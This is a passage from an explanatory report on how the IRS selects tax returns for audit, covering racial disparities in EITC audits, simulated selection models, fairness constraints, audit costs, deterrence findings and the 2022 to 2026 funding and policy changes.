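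Whether this explains the real audit gap depends on how closely the simulated credit model resembles the IRS's confidential one. The gaps are similar, at 1.75 percentage points in the simulation and 1.96 in reality, but two different systems could produce the same gap by coincidence. The IRS's actual audits are stronger evidence, because it audited claimants with high predicted credit errors much more often, while predicted total tax had a much weaker link to audits. The credit target also matches the stated purpose of the Dependent Database.

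Changing the target would have meant more audits of business accounts, and the IRS could probably have afforded fewer audits overall. Audits of blameless claimants would not have increased, since about 90% of the returns selected by either prediction model contained some underreporting.

An agency might still have reasons to put credits first. Refunds are hard to recover, and some policymakers regard a wrongly paid benefit as worse than an equal amount of unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other errors. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that Congress and two government watchdogs nonetheless pressed for more audits of EITC claimants, and it blames official reports on improper payments, which single out the credit.

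### The part of the gap that the target does not explain

If the IRS had known the credit errors on each return in advance and chosen audits on that basis, it would still have audited Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others. That gap of 1.08 percentage points is 55% of the actual one. Prediction errors may explain much of the rest, because the simulated gap widened to 1.75 points when the random forest's predictions replaced perfect knowledge of the errors.

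The effect of these errors can be calculated for each racial group. Let c be the share of the group that the oracle would select, m the share of those people whom the model misses, and f the share of everyone else whom the model selects by mistake. Then:

Audit rate = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle would select (c) | 2.309% | 1.230% |
| Of those, model misses (m) | 71.5% | 82.3% |
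| Of everyone else, model selects (f) | 2.236% | 0.886% |
| Correct selections, c(1 − m) | 0.657% | 0.218% |
| Mistaken selections, (1 − c)f | 2.184% | 0.875% |
| Audit rate | 2.841% | 1.093% |

In both groups, most of the people the model selected were not among those with the largest credit errors. These mistaken selections were two and a half times as common among Black claimants and account for 1.31 of the 1.75 points in the simulated gap. Few of the people selected by mistake had no credit error at all, since 85.5% of all the returns the model selected contained one. Most had modest errors that the model misclassified as very large.

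An agency would not notice this by comparing success rates. The oracle would also have picked about 23% of the Black claimants whom the model selected and 20% of the others.

Elzayn and colleagues found a similar pattern in a measure the IRS uses to judge whether a child on a return is ineligible. They checked the measure against random audit results. Among claimants whose children qualified, it wrongly flagged about 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. It missed 76% of the true errors among Black claimants and 84% among others.

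These figures show that the IRS measure catches fewer than half of the errors in either group, and that its false alarms add to the number of Black claimants under suspicion. They don't prove that a flag is less reliable for Black claimants. A group with more errors usually also has more returns that look doubtful, so it will have more false alarms even if flags are equally reliable in both groups. The rounded published shares imply that flags were right roughly 60% of the time for Black claimants and half the time for others.

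Birth records that lack the father's name are one likely source of those mistakes. That would fit the especially wide audit gap among unmarried men who claim children. But outsiders can't work out how many audits the missing names cause without knowing how much weight the IRS gives to birth records.

The researchers also tried to make the model less unequal without changing its target. They identified the 20 features that mattered most to its predictions of credit errors, removed the six of those that differed most by race, and retrained it. The new model performed about as well at the usual audit rate and produced a much smaller racial gap. They did not name the six features, and removing them from the IRS's own model might not have the same effect. Still, the test suggests that the agency could remove some of the gap with little or no loss in detected errors. GAO found that the IRS's regular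 reviews of its automated selection did not consider unintended bias in the data and assumptions.

Several other explanations account for less of the gap. When the team compared claimants with similar incomes and family types who had prepared their returns in the same way, 1.42 of the 1.96 points remained. Adjusting only for whether people prepared their own returns made almost no difference. Excluding audits that began because two people had claimed the same child reduced the gap only to 1.89 points.

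Predicting amounts instead of chances does not explain the gap either. For credit errors, a model that estimated the chance of an error of at least $100 produced a smaller racial gap than one that estimated the amount, but for total tax, the chance model gave the higher relative audit rate for Black claimants. The choice between chance and amount has a much clearer effect on which income groups face audits.

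### Chance or amount: the effect by income

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the same random audits but included all taxpayers, not only those who claimed the EITC. Vertical equity means appropriately different treatment for people in different positions, in this case people with different incomes. In the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax by $200 or more rose with income, and the average amount understated was largest in the top tenth by income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited people with reported incomes of about $7,000 to $26,000 more often than people in any higher tenth.

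The researchers wrote the agency's task as a maximisation problem. For each taxpayer i, let δᵢ be the true tax minus the reported tax, and let aᵢ be 1 if the agency audits the return and 0 if it doesn't. With N taxpayers and a maximum audit rate of K, the agency wants to choose the audits that

maximise Σ aᵢδᵢ, subject to (1/N) Σ aᵢ ≤ K

They set K at 0.644%, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. The agency doesn't know δᵢ before the audit, so it has to rank people by an estimate based on Xᵢ, the information it holds about each return:

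Classification: Pr(δᵢ ≥ $200 | Xᵢ)

Regression: E(δᵢ | Xᵢ)

The team trained models of both kinds on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. To represent the IRS's traditional method, they used linear discriminant analysis, which gives each entry on a return a fixed weight and uses the weighted total to separate likely underreporters from everyone else. According to Henderson and colleagues, a long-standing IRS scoring system, the Discriminant Function, is a modified version of this technique that the agency trains on random audits.

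| Selection method | Underreported tax found per year | No-change rate | Overlap with the oracle's selections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $29.40 billion | 0% | 100% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest, classification | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | Under 1% |
| Random forest, regression | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% |

The random forest classifier was very good at finding people who had made an error. Only 35 of every 1,000 audits would have found no error, against 128 with the simpler method. But it found half as much money, and it concentrated audits on people with lower-middle and middle incomes, selecting almost nobody in the top fifth. Gradient boosting, another flexible technique, also raised less revenue than the simpler method when used for classification, and it too selected few people in the top fifth.

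A made-up case shows how better prediction can push audits down the income scale. Suppose 60% of high earners underreport, but nothing on their returns distinguishes them from the rest. Among lower earners, 40% underreport, and one in 20 files a return with an unusual combination of entries that turns out to be wrong 97% of the time. A simple model that can't detect the combination scores every high earner at 60% and every lower earner at 40%, so high earners get audited. A flexible model detects it and scores those few lower earners at 97%. If the agency has only enough staff to audit that group, no high earner gets audited. The no-change rate falls from 40% to 3%. Revenue also falls if high earners' errors are much larger.

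Black and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their simulations, because errors at high incomes are harder to predict. In a related finding, Henderson and colleagues report that giving extra priority to returns on which the model's predictions were uncertain selected more high earners but did not bring in more money. They caution that limits in measuring high earners' true tax might explain the result.

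Raising the threshold for what counts as an error moved the classifier's audits to high earners only when the threshold reached $10,000. At $1,000, the audits fell on much the same incomes as at $200. At $5,000, they shifted further towards lower incomes, perhaps because wrongly claimed credits can add up to more than $5,000 but seldom to more than $10,000. At $10,000, 64% of the audits ended in no change, which by the study's definition includes any error below $10,000.

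The regression version of the random forest, which predicts the amount, found more than three times as much money as the classifier with the same number of audits. Its audit rates rose almost steadily with income and were close to the oracle's in most income groups. But it selected fewer than one in four of the individuals the oracle would have chosen, so it matched the oracle far better on which income groups to audit than on which people within them.

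Sorting people by reported income also hides part of the pattern, since people who conceal income look poorer than they are. The oracle audited about 2% of the top tenth by reported income, but about 4.5% of the top tenth by the income that examiners established.

Neither the simple model nor the regression models reproduced the IRS's high audit rates at the lowest incomes. The high rates almost disappeared when Black and colleagues left out EITC claimants with little or no business income. This suggests that the IRS audited so many low earners because of its separate programme for checking credits, not because of the older scoring formula.

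### Why fairness constraints did little

Instead of changing what a model predicts, an agency could require it to treat income groups evenly. Black and colleagues tried this with the random forest classifier, using standard methods from computer science. They tested three versions:

- equal audit rates in every tenth of the income range
- equal chances of an audit for people in error, whatever their income
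- "equalised odds", which adds equal chances for people who are not in error.

There was some reason to expect equalised odds to help. For two income groups of equal size, let m₁ and m₂ be the number of people in error, β the share of people in error whom the agency audits, and α the share of everyone else whom it audits. If β and α are the same in both groups, the difference in the number of audits is

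A₂ − A₁ = (β − α)(m₂ − m₁)

If people with errors on their returns are more likely to be audited than people without them, the group with more errors must receive more audits. Errors become more common as income rises, so audits should too.

| Constraint on the classifier | Underreported tax found per year | No-change rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Equal audit rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
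| Equal chances for people in error | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalised odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Audit rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |

All three standard constraints lost money, and none of them held under the audit limit. The methods control the classifier's yes-or-no predictions for the whole population, but the agency audits only the 0.644% of people with the highest scores. Under the equal-rates constraint, for instance, the classifier flagged between 35% and 37% of people in every income group in the training data, as intended. But the highest scores were spread unevenly, and in the test data virtually none of the audits went to the top four tenths by income, where reported incomes start at about $47,000.

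The team also tried adjusting each group's cut-off between yes and no after training. For the first two constraints, this didn't change the audits, because moving the cut-off doesn't affect the people at the very top of the list.

The last row of the table shows a monotonicity rule that the researchers applied directly to the audits, under which no income group may have a lower audit rate than the group below it. The rule cost only $50 million a year. The classifier's most confident selections included many people in the fourth tenth, so the solution gave every higher tenth the same audit rate as the fourth. The oracle would have chosen only 1% of the people selected. The rule ensured that high earners were audited, but the classifier still picked those most likely to have made any error, however small.

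### More audits of compliant people

Regression raises more revenue than the classifier, but 233 of every 1,000 audits would have found no substantial error, compared with 35 for the classifier. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who is audited and what they go through. A low earner may wait months for a frozen refund and have trouble finding documents to prove where a child lives. A high earner's audit is often longer and more intrusive. Black and colleagues did not measure these burdens, so their results can't show which method does less harm to compliant people.

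Henderson and colleagues report that selecting for revenue led to fewer no-change audits, as well as more audits of high earners. This can be consistent with the finding because the two studies make different comparisons. Henderson and colleagues compared revenue-seeking selection with methods that choose more people at random, which inevitably include many compliant people. A regression model can have a lower no-change rate than random selection and still have a much higher one than a classifier built to find certain errors.

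### How well the simulations describe the real IRS

The simulations are strong evidence about what happens when an agency changes only its target. They are weaker evidence about the IRS, because Black and colleagues did not have the agency's exact models or complete procedures. Elzayn's team knew more but could not publish it. Real selection also involves fixed rules, tips and examiners' judgement, which may offset or reinforce a model's choices.

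Some newer IRS models predict neither the chance of an error nor its amount, the two targets compared in the simulations, because they do not learn from past audit results. The simulations therefore don't show whom these models would select. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes such models for individual returns. They learn how the entries on current returns normally relate to one another and use this to spot possible errors. One already sorts returns for examination, which staff used to do. Another, which chooses the returns to examine, was still in a pilot, and its published description is partly blacked out. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its new models did better than the old methods. The IRS agreed to set one up if it had the staff.

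Random audits miss some evasion by the richest people, so even the oracle probably assigns them too few audits. This strengthens the equity case for predicting amounts, but a model trained on these audits can't learn to find what the examiners overlooked. The simulations also assume that people would keep filing the same returns. If the IRS largely stopped checking claims about children, more people might make false ones. Neither research team tried to estimate this effect.

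A trial on real returns would answer some of these questions. According to the Treasury Department letter, the IRS began in 2023 to change how its risk scores use information about where children live, and it promised to publish the results of two pilot methods for selecting EITC audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* reports that by 2025 the IRS had developed and tested two new EITC models but did not yet have results.

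Future simulations depend on the IRS continuing to audit enough people at random. The agency has been piloting AI to choose the returns for its research audits and had not finished documenting how the models work, according to MeriTalk's *GAO IRS Must Document Key Components in AI Tax Gap Pilot*. Audits chosen with a model's help can still produce sound data. Henderson and colleagues designed a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection but keeps selection partly random. If the IRS records each return's chance, researchers can correct for it by counting a return with a one-in-50 chance as 50 returns. The estimates are then right on average, though less precise. When the team chose only the returns with the highest predicted errors, their estimates of underreporting in the whole population were substantially wrong.

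Staff cuts may be a more immediate threat to the data. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials said that with fewer audits, the agency may not have enough results to train new models or update old ones. One official said the IRS might never use a model it had built to prioritise returns for audit, because there may be no staff left to do the audits.

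## Cost and budget data: why agencies favour cheap cases

Most audits of EITC claimants cost the IRS little. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of an audit at $369.70 for claimants with substantial business income and $23.09 for all others, a ratio of 16 to 1. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to prefer the cheap audits, even when the expensive ones find more unpaid tax.

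In the earlier example, an agency chooses between return A, which claims credits for children and has a 90% chance of a $5,000 error, and return B, which reports a small business and has a 40% chance of $30,000 in unpaid tax.

| | Return A | Return B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected unpaid tax | $4,500 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23.09 | $369.70 |
| Expected gain after costs | $4,477 | $11,630 |
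| Unpaid tax found per dollar spent | $195 | $32 |

B is the better choice if the IRS can do only one audit, but A is far better if money is the limit. With $36,970, the agency could audit 100 returns like B and find $1.2 million, or about 1,600 returns like A and find $7.2 million. Auditing the returns like A would also put about 160 people without errors through an audit, compared with 60 for B. The IRS would need enough returns like A, though. If there were only 100, it could audit them all for $2,309 and would have to spend the rest of the money on returns like B.

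The same problem arises if the IRS ranks claimants by total unpaid tax instead of credit errors. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, that change raised the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. At the average costs above, the cost per audit would rise from about $33 to about $345, while the unpaid tax found per audit would rise from $5,952 to $10,164. The IRS would find about $13.50 for each extra dollar it spent, so the change is well worth paying for if the IRS can get the money. If its budget stayed the same, it would have to drop about nine-tenths of its audits of claimants and would find roughly a sixth as much unpaid tax as before.

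Published costs vary a lot depending on what they include. The Bipartisan Policy Center says the average audit of an EITC recipient takes five hours. If that audit cost $23.09, examiners would be paid less than $5 an hour, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Beer and colleagues cite averages of $564 for an audit by letter and $6,418 for one face to face, and the second figure includes overheads such as management and buildings. At these costs, auditing return A by letter would still bring in about $8 per dollar spent, while auditing return B in person would bring in less than $2.

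In the 1990s, the IRS did more than 80% of its audits in person. By 2023 it handled around 85% of individual income tax audits by mail. Beer and colleagues think tighter budgets probably contributed to the change, along with digitalisation and AI.

### Selecting audits with a fixed amount of money

Black and colleagues simulated how a limited budget affects audit selection. They fixed spending at $125 million, their estimate of the average cost of the IRS's audits in 2010 to 2014, whereas their other simulations fixed the number of audits. They estimated each audit's cost by multiplying the hours examiners had spent on past audits by the examiners' hourly pay, then averaging the results for people with similar incomes and tax forms.

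Let rᵢ be the predicted return from auditing person i, cᵢ the cost, and M the budget. As before, aᵢ is 1 if the agency audits the person and 0 if it doesn't. The agency wants to

maximise Σ aᵢrᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢcᵢ ≤ M

Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. If the last item can be split, the best solution is to rank the items by rᵢ/cᵢ and work down the list until the bag is full. For an audit agency, that means ranking people by return per dollar.

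Audits in the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. A high earner's tax return would therefore need a predicted error up to 41 times as large to rank equally with one of the cheapest cases. These cost differences outweighed the differences between the models, so ranking by return per dollar spent sent almost all the audits to people with lower incomes, whichever model made the predictions.

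The researchers compared this with a "naive" method that takes the highest predictions first and ignores cost.

| Source of predictions | Tax found, ignoring cost | No-change rate | Tax found, ranking by return per dollar | No-change rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Random forest, classification | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
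| Random forest, regression | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

Selecting audits by the predicted size of the error raised the most money when the number of audits was fixed. When the budget was fixed instead and the cost of each audit was ignored, this method raised less than selecting by the predicted chance of an error, because the money ran out after relatively few expensive audits. Ranking by return per dollar solved that problem but undid the shift towards high earners. Black and colleagues conclude that the IRS would need a larger audit budget to get both the extra revenue and the fairer distribution by income.

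The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Spending $125 million to find $18.8 billion is a return of about $150 per dollar. The costs cover only examiners' time on the audit itself, not overheads or legal fees. The simulation also takes its costs from ordinary audits, many done by letter, but takes the unpaid tax from random audits that check nearly every line. A letter asking where a child lives would not find everything that a full examination would, so the simulation probably makes cheap audits look more productive than they are.

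Still, the simulated pattern resembles the IRS's real audits of 2014 returns. The agency's staffing also shifted toward mail audits between 2010 and 2019, when it lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail and 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. This doesn't prove that the IRS was ranking people by return per dollar, but doing so would be an understandable response to shrinking budgets, and the staff cuts since 2025 create the same pressure.

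### How unanswered letters keep costs down

Black and colleagues point out that the low cost of auditing poorer people partly results from policy. The IRS chose to check credits by mail, and it treats a missing reply as an admission of error. When a claimant sends in school records and a birth certificate, an examiner has to read them and may dispute them, whereas a claimant who never replies takes up very little staff time.

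In *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018) examined about 1.3 million mail audits of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims on returns for 2008 to 2015, leaving out the riskiest returns, which the IRS always audits. In 76% of the audits of self-employed people and 80% of those of wage earners, the claimant lost the credit because the letter never arrived, they didn't answer it or they didn't send enough proof. Only about 15% of audits ended with the claimant agreeing that they were ineligible, and 5% to 7% ended with the IRS allowing the full credit.

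The IRS therefore never established the facts behind most of the credits it refused. Some of the people who did not reply may not have been entitled to the money, since someone who knows a claim is false has little reason to answer. The researchers could not separate fraud from confusion.

Nonresponse also affects how productive the audits seem. Suppose the IRS sends letters to 100 people with returns like A and nobody answers. Its records will show 100 errors worth $500,000, although ten of the claims were valid. Helping those ten people reply would raise its costs and reduce its recorded savings. The IRS gives more help in its random audits, where examiners talk to people and work through the return with them, and far fewer people fail to respond.

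About 85% to 90% of correspondence audits of EITC returns lead to a change each year, so the IRS's no-change rate is low. Among audits in which the claimant either agreed to lose the credit or kept all of it, about three in ten ended with the credit allowed. That share can't be applied to the other audits, because people who see an audit through may have better claims than people who don't. But it shows how much the no-change rate depends on counting claimants who don't respond as having made an error. In the dollar-budget simulation, ranking by return per dollar gave no-change rates of around a third. Rates that high would look bad to a manager, but real correspondence audits largely avoid them.

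### What happens to claimants afterwards

Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) revised the paper using a narrower sample and a longer follow-up. They compared audited claimants with unaudited ones who had similar risk scores. Which of these people the IRS audited depended partly on chance, because the number of returns coming in varies over the filing season. Nearly all the people in the sample still had risk scores in the top 3% of claimants.

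A year after the audit, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the EITC, while the rate in the audited group was about 30 percentage points lower. Much of the drop came from people who stopped filing tax returns. Average refunds fell by $1,700 to $1,800 in the first year, and over seven years the loss totalled about $5,200 for self-employed people and $7,000 for wage earners.

The audits probably deterred some valid claims as well as false ones. Even claimants who had proved their case became roughly 10% less likely to claim afterwards, though this comparison is rougher and can't rule out other differences between the groups. In the 2018 version, the researchers estimated that 30% to 40% of audited people who still seemed eligible didn't claim the next year. They were more cautious in 2023, because tax records don't contain everything needed to determine who is eligible.

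Other adults also claimed some of the children. Including those claims, the fall in EITC claiming was about 20 percentage points instead of 30. If a father wrongly claims a child whom the grandmother could have claimed, the government loses the difference between the two credits, not the father's full credit.

The people with the highest estimated chance of an audit were the most likely to keep claiming. If those estimates are a good guide to who breaks the rules, the letters had the weakest effect on the people the IRS most wanted to deter.

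### Higher returns from auditing high earners

The dollar-budget simulation suggests that audits of low earners are the best value for money. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They found that an extra $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

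In the 2023 version of their study, Boning and colleagues used internal IRS accounts and about 710,000 in-person audits of individual returns for 2010 to 2014. The average audit took 28.7 hours and cost $1,097 in examiners' pay. Adding training, managers, benefits, buildings, computers, appeals and debt collection brought the total to $6,418. The average audit raised $13,930 after discounting for delay, or $2.17 per dollar spent.

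Each audit of the top 0.1% cost $15,170, about three times as much as an audit of the bottom half, but brought in $95,491, about 19 times as much. The researchers then made two adjustments, which the table adds one at a time.

| Income group, in-person audits only | Average return per dollar | Return on an extra dollar | Including tax paid in later years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | Just over $5 |
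| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | About $3 | Nearly $13 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $3.20 | About $4.30 | $18.20, if deterrence is the same |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.62 | $36.00, if deterrence is the same |

Boning and colleagues first adjust for overheads that wouldn't grow with the number of audits. They estimate that about 27% of costs are fixed in this way, so an extra audit costs about 73% of the average. They also had to show that extra audits would find as much as existing ones. The IRS audited 0.92% of returns for 2010 but only 0.56% for 2014, a cut of about 40%. If it had dropped its least productive audits first, the remaining ones should have brought in more on average, but revenue stayed at about 11 times examiners' direct pay throughout. This is good evidence about reversing those cuts, but weaker evidence about expanding audits well beyond the 2010 level.

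The second adjustment is for deterrence, meaning the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit. Boning and colleagues followed people picked for random audits for up to 14 years. The extra tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. For the 90th to 99th percentile, the calculation is roughly

$2.18 ÷ 0.73 × (1 + 3.2) ≈ $12.50

The deterrent effect was similar across incomes, but the sample contained too few people in the top 1% to measure it precisely there. The last two figures in the table are therefore based on the assumption that the very rich respond like everyone else. Even if deterrence is excluded, the return is several times higher at the top than at the bottom.

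### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably in the audits they compare. Black and colleagues mostly compare mail audits of low earners with in-person audits of high earners, while Boning and colleagues compare only in-person audits. The $5 figure from Boning and colleagues therefore doesn't describe the usual audit of an EITC claimant, since the IRS did 94% of those by mail for 2014. It is quite possible that mail audits of low earners bring in the most money per dollar spent, and that in-person audits bring in the most when they target the rich.

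The two studies also measure money differently. Black and colleagues count unpaid tax that random audits found, whether or not the government would ever collect it. Boning and colleagues count money that the IRS collected or is likely to collect, including penalties and interest. Over 40% of that money came in only after a case had gone to debt collection. When the government freezes a refund, it already has the money and doesn't need to collect it. Neither study's main results include this advantage of letters.

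Audits by letter look less cheap when all costs are counted. The simulation's gap of up to 41 to 1 counts only examiners' time and compares the most expensive group with the least expensive. With overheads included, the average in-person audit costs about 11 times as much as the average audit by letter. The two ratios compare different groups, so the fall from 41 to 11 only roughly indicates how much overheads matter.

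The disagreement is wider because only Boning and colleagues include deterrence. They measured it after thorough audits with personal contact, so it would be a mistake to multiply the proceeds of letters by the same 3.2. Guyton and colleagues found that letters reduce later EITC claims, but some of that saving may be money that people were entitled to, and counting it as revenue would reward the IRS for discouraging valid claims.

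Black and colleagues ask how to spend a fixed budget, whereas Boning and colleagues ask how much revenue a larger budget would bring in. An IRS manager facing cuts might reasonably choose letters, while Congress could reasonably fund more audits of high earners.

Cost can't explain everything the IRS did, though. Its in-person audits of the bottom half brought in less than they cost, while those of the top 0.1% brought in more than six times their cost. An agency interested only in revenue would have moved examiners from the bottom half to the top 0.1%. According to Boning and colleagues, IRS guidelines suggest that auditors keep a balanced mix of cases, using several criteria unrelated to revenue.

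Boning and colleagues also used an IRS survey to estimate the burden on taxpayers. They divided what people would pay to avoid an audit by the net revenue it raises. For additional in-person audits, the cost to taxpayers was $1.40 per dollar raised in the bottom half of the income distribution and $1.13 in the 90th to 99th percentile. By this measure, moving audits up the income scale would do less harm for the same revenue, even before giving extra weight to poorer people's losses.

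### The 1997 bargain and the reporting rules

The IRS also had a political reason to concentrate on the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues, citing an account from 2000, trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. The extra enforcement money and the access to custody records also date from 1997.

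Federal law also requires agencies to estimate their improper payments. For the EITC, this effectively obliges the IRS to do a minimum number of random audits. The law doesn't set the number of operational audits, so the IRS could do fewer of those without breaking it. The government gives the EITC and two other refundable credits the same high-priority label.

The reporting still creates pressure, because it gives the credit an official error rate that politicians can quote. Ordinary unpaid income tax doesn't count towards that rate because it isn't a government payment. Governments can also apply pressure more directly, as the Dutch government did with recovery targets for benefit fraud.

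### The case for checking the credit heavily

The official error rate was about 32% in 2022 and, according to Guyton and colleagues, never fell below 22.8% between fiscal years 2006 and 2022. Elzayn and colleagues put the annual cost of the credit at $64 billion, so a 32% rate would mean about $20 billion a year in errors. An IRS study from 2014 found that 43% to 50% of claimants had claimed too much.

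Little prevents these errors before the return comes in. EITC claimants assess their own eligibility, usually with a one-page form or a few questions in tax software, whereas in many other social programmes a caseworker decides who is eligible. Self-assessment makes the credit easy to claim, and about 80% to 85% of eligible people do so. It also means an audit may be the first time anyone asks for proof of where a child lives.

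Most EITC claimants are very unlikely to be audited. For 2008 to 2015, an average of 78% of EITC returns raised no warning signs and never received a risk score. Some programme of checks before payment is easy to defend, given the error rate, the low cost of a letter and the difficulty of recovering money the IRS has already paid.

It is harder to decide how large the programme should be. Boning and colleagues cite estimates that more than $500 billion in tax goes unpaid each year and that the top tenth of earners may owe over 60% of it. That is at least 15 times the rough estimate of EITC errors, yet EITC claimants have received about 40% or more of individual audits in recent years. The official EITC error rate also ignores any credit that another adult could have claimed for the same child. A high error rate is a reason to check claims, but it doesn't justify a process in which most people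 lose the credit without the IRS finding out whether they qualified.

### Who can afford to fight an audit

An EITC claimant has 30 days to answer the letter. If the claimant doesn't reply, the IRS sends further notices, and a case with no response at all lasts about six months. Claimants who disagree with the result have 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court. They can phone for help, but no single examiner is responsible for their case. Elzayn and colleagues note that low earners may have more trouble understanding the notice, finding the documents and getting expert advice.

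Claimants who lose must also send an extra form to claim the credit again, and some tax software can't file that form electronically. The IRS can ban people from claiming the credit for two years if it finds that they recklessly disregarded the rules, or for ten if they did so wilfully.

In-person audits give people more chances to argue their side. The taxpayer meets an examiner, can take a disagreement to the IRS's appeals office and can then go to court. Appeals and court cases add only $170 to the average cost of these audits, so they aren't the main reason in-person audits are expensive. But a few very long disputes can cost much more than the average, and an examiner who expects the taxpayer to dispute the result may spend more time preparing the case.

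Elzayn and colleagues warn that taking costs into account could lead the IRS to avoid the people most likely to contest its findings. This would be unfair to everyone else, and it would give taxpayers who can afford good lawyers a reason to make their audits as expensive as possible.

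## Before and after: the IRS turn towards high earners and its reversal, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend by 2031, on top of its annual budget. Black and colleagues had concluded from their simulations that the agency would need a bigger audit budget to raise more money and audit more high earners, and the act provided one. Congress then took back most of the money. It cancelled about $1.4 billion in June 2023 and $20.2 billion in March 2024, blocked another $20.2 billion from September 2024, and cancelled about $11.7 billion in February 2026. That left roughly $25.9 billion, according to GAO.

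The rise and fall of this funding is a rough test of whether money and policy can change who gets audited. The test has no control group, and the IRS also changed its scoring model and planning during these years, so funding alone can't explain all the changes in audits.

### The $400,000 line

Also in August 2022, the Treasury Secretary directed the IRS not to use the new money to raise audit rates for small businesses or for households earning less than $400,000 a year. To show compliance, the IRS has to calculate the share of filers under $400,000 that it audits and compare it with the share for 2018, its base year. In August 2024, TIGTA reported that the IRS had not settled how to calculate this. The method was still a draft in May 2025, when the IRS said the directive remained in effect.

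Which side of the line people fall on depends on what they report. The IRS uses total positive income, which adds up the positive amounts on a return and ignores losses, so someone with a $500,000 salary and a $450,000 business loss is above the line. But a contractor who earned $1 million and declared $300,000 is below it and gets the same protection as someone who really earned $300,000.

The directive did not say how the IRS should distribute audits below the income threshold, so the agency could have complied while auditing the same EITC claimants as before. The directive is also hard to reconcile with the remedy that Elzayn and colleagues simulated, which ranks claimants by total unpaid tax. That ranking selects mostly people with substantial business income, so the IRS would have to audit more of the small business owners the directive was meant to protect.

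### Half as many EITC audits

The biggest change for low earners came from the IRS's response to the findings on race. Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, acknowledged the disparity in 2023. That September he told Congress that the agency would do fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, offer more outreach and education, and put more resources into dealing with unscrupulous preparers. He also said early tests suggested that a new selection process could increase the return on each dollar spent and reduce the disparity.

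TIGTA counted the audits started by the Taxpayer Services Division, which handles most EITC audits.

| Taxpayer Services Division | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| All audits started | 248,133 | 246,628 |
| Planned full-time staff for EITC audits | 926 | 380 |
| Planned full-time staff for other audits | 261 | 743 |

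EITC audits fell by 53% in a year, but the division replaced the roughly 97,000 it dropped with about 96,000 other audits. Nearly all the individual audits planned for the division in 2024 concerned people with incomes below $400,000, so the added audits were not of high earners. TIGTA thought the cut in EITC audits made it more likely that the IRS would meet the Treasury directive. But because the division's total hardly changed, any large fall in audits of people below $400,000 must have come from other parts of the agency.

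Both kinds of audit also required similar amounts of staff time. In both years, the IRS started roughly 200 to 250 audits of each kind per planned full-time worker, or about eight to eleven hours per audit. The average in-person audit studied by Boning and colleagues took 28.7 hours. The IRS could therefore halve its EITC audits without a larger workforce in this division, which suggests that the earlier number was largely a management choice.

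If the IRS had cut the 2014 audit rates of Black and other claimants by the same 53%, the gap between them would have shrunk from almost two percentage points to less than one, but the IRS would still have audited Black claimants nearly three times as often. The effect on the gap among all taxpayers also depends on who the IRS chose for the additional audits, and TIGTA's counts don't include those taxpayers' race or income.

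### The new scoring model and two pilots

To change the ratio, the IRS would have to select claimants differently. The scoring model it introduced in 2024 still works inside the Dependent Database. The IRS did a preliminary analysis of race in the audits the model selected, but told TIGTA it was too early to report findings because most of the audits had not yet closed.

In 2024 the agency also developed two machine-learning models to test on audits that begin after it has paid the refund. One selects EITC returns based on whether the claimant seems eligible for refundable credits. It would replace the Dependent Database's rules and filters, including the checks on where a child lives and how they are related to the claimant. The IRS planned to start this pilot in fiscal 2025 and expected results about a year later.

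The other pilot started in August 2024 and looks for doubtful business expenses on the returns of people who claim the EITC or other refundable credits. The IRS designed it to explore the finding by Elzayn and colleagues that auditing more complex returns could raise more money and reduce the disparity. The agency expected preliminary results in June 2025. Officials believed that prioritizing larger businesses might reduce the Black share of people eligible for audit.

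The eligibility model could probably remove only part of the racial gap. In the simulations run on random audit data, better predictions of credit errors narrowed the gap, but even perfect predictions did not close it.

The business-expenses pilot comes closer to targeting total tax, but it is a limited test of that idea because the IRS conducts the pilot's audits by mail and questions only expenses. An auditor can request a self-employed plumber's receipts by mail, but is much less likely to uncover unrecorded cash jobs that way.

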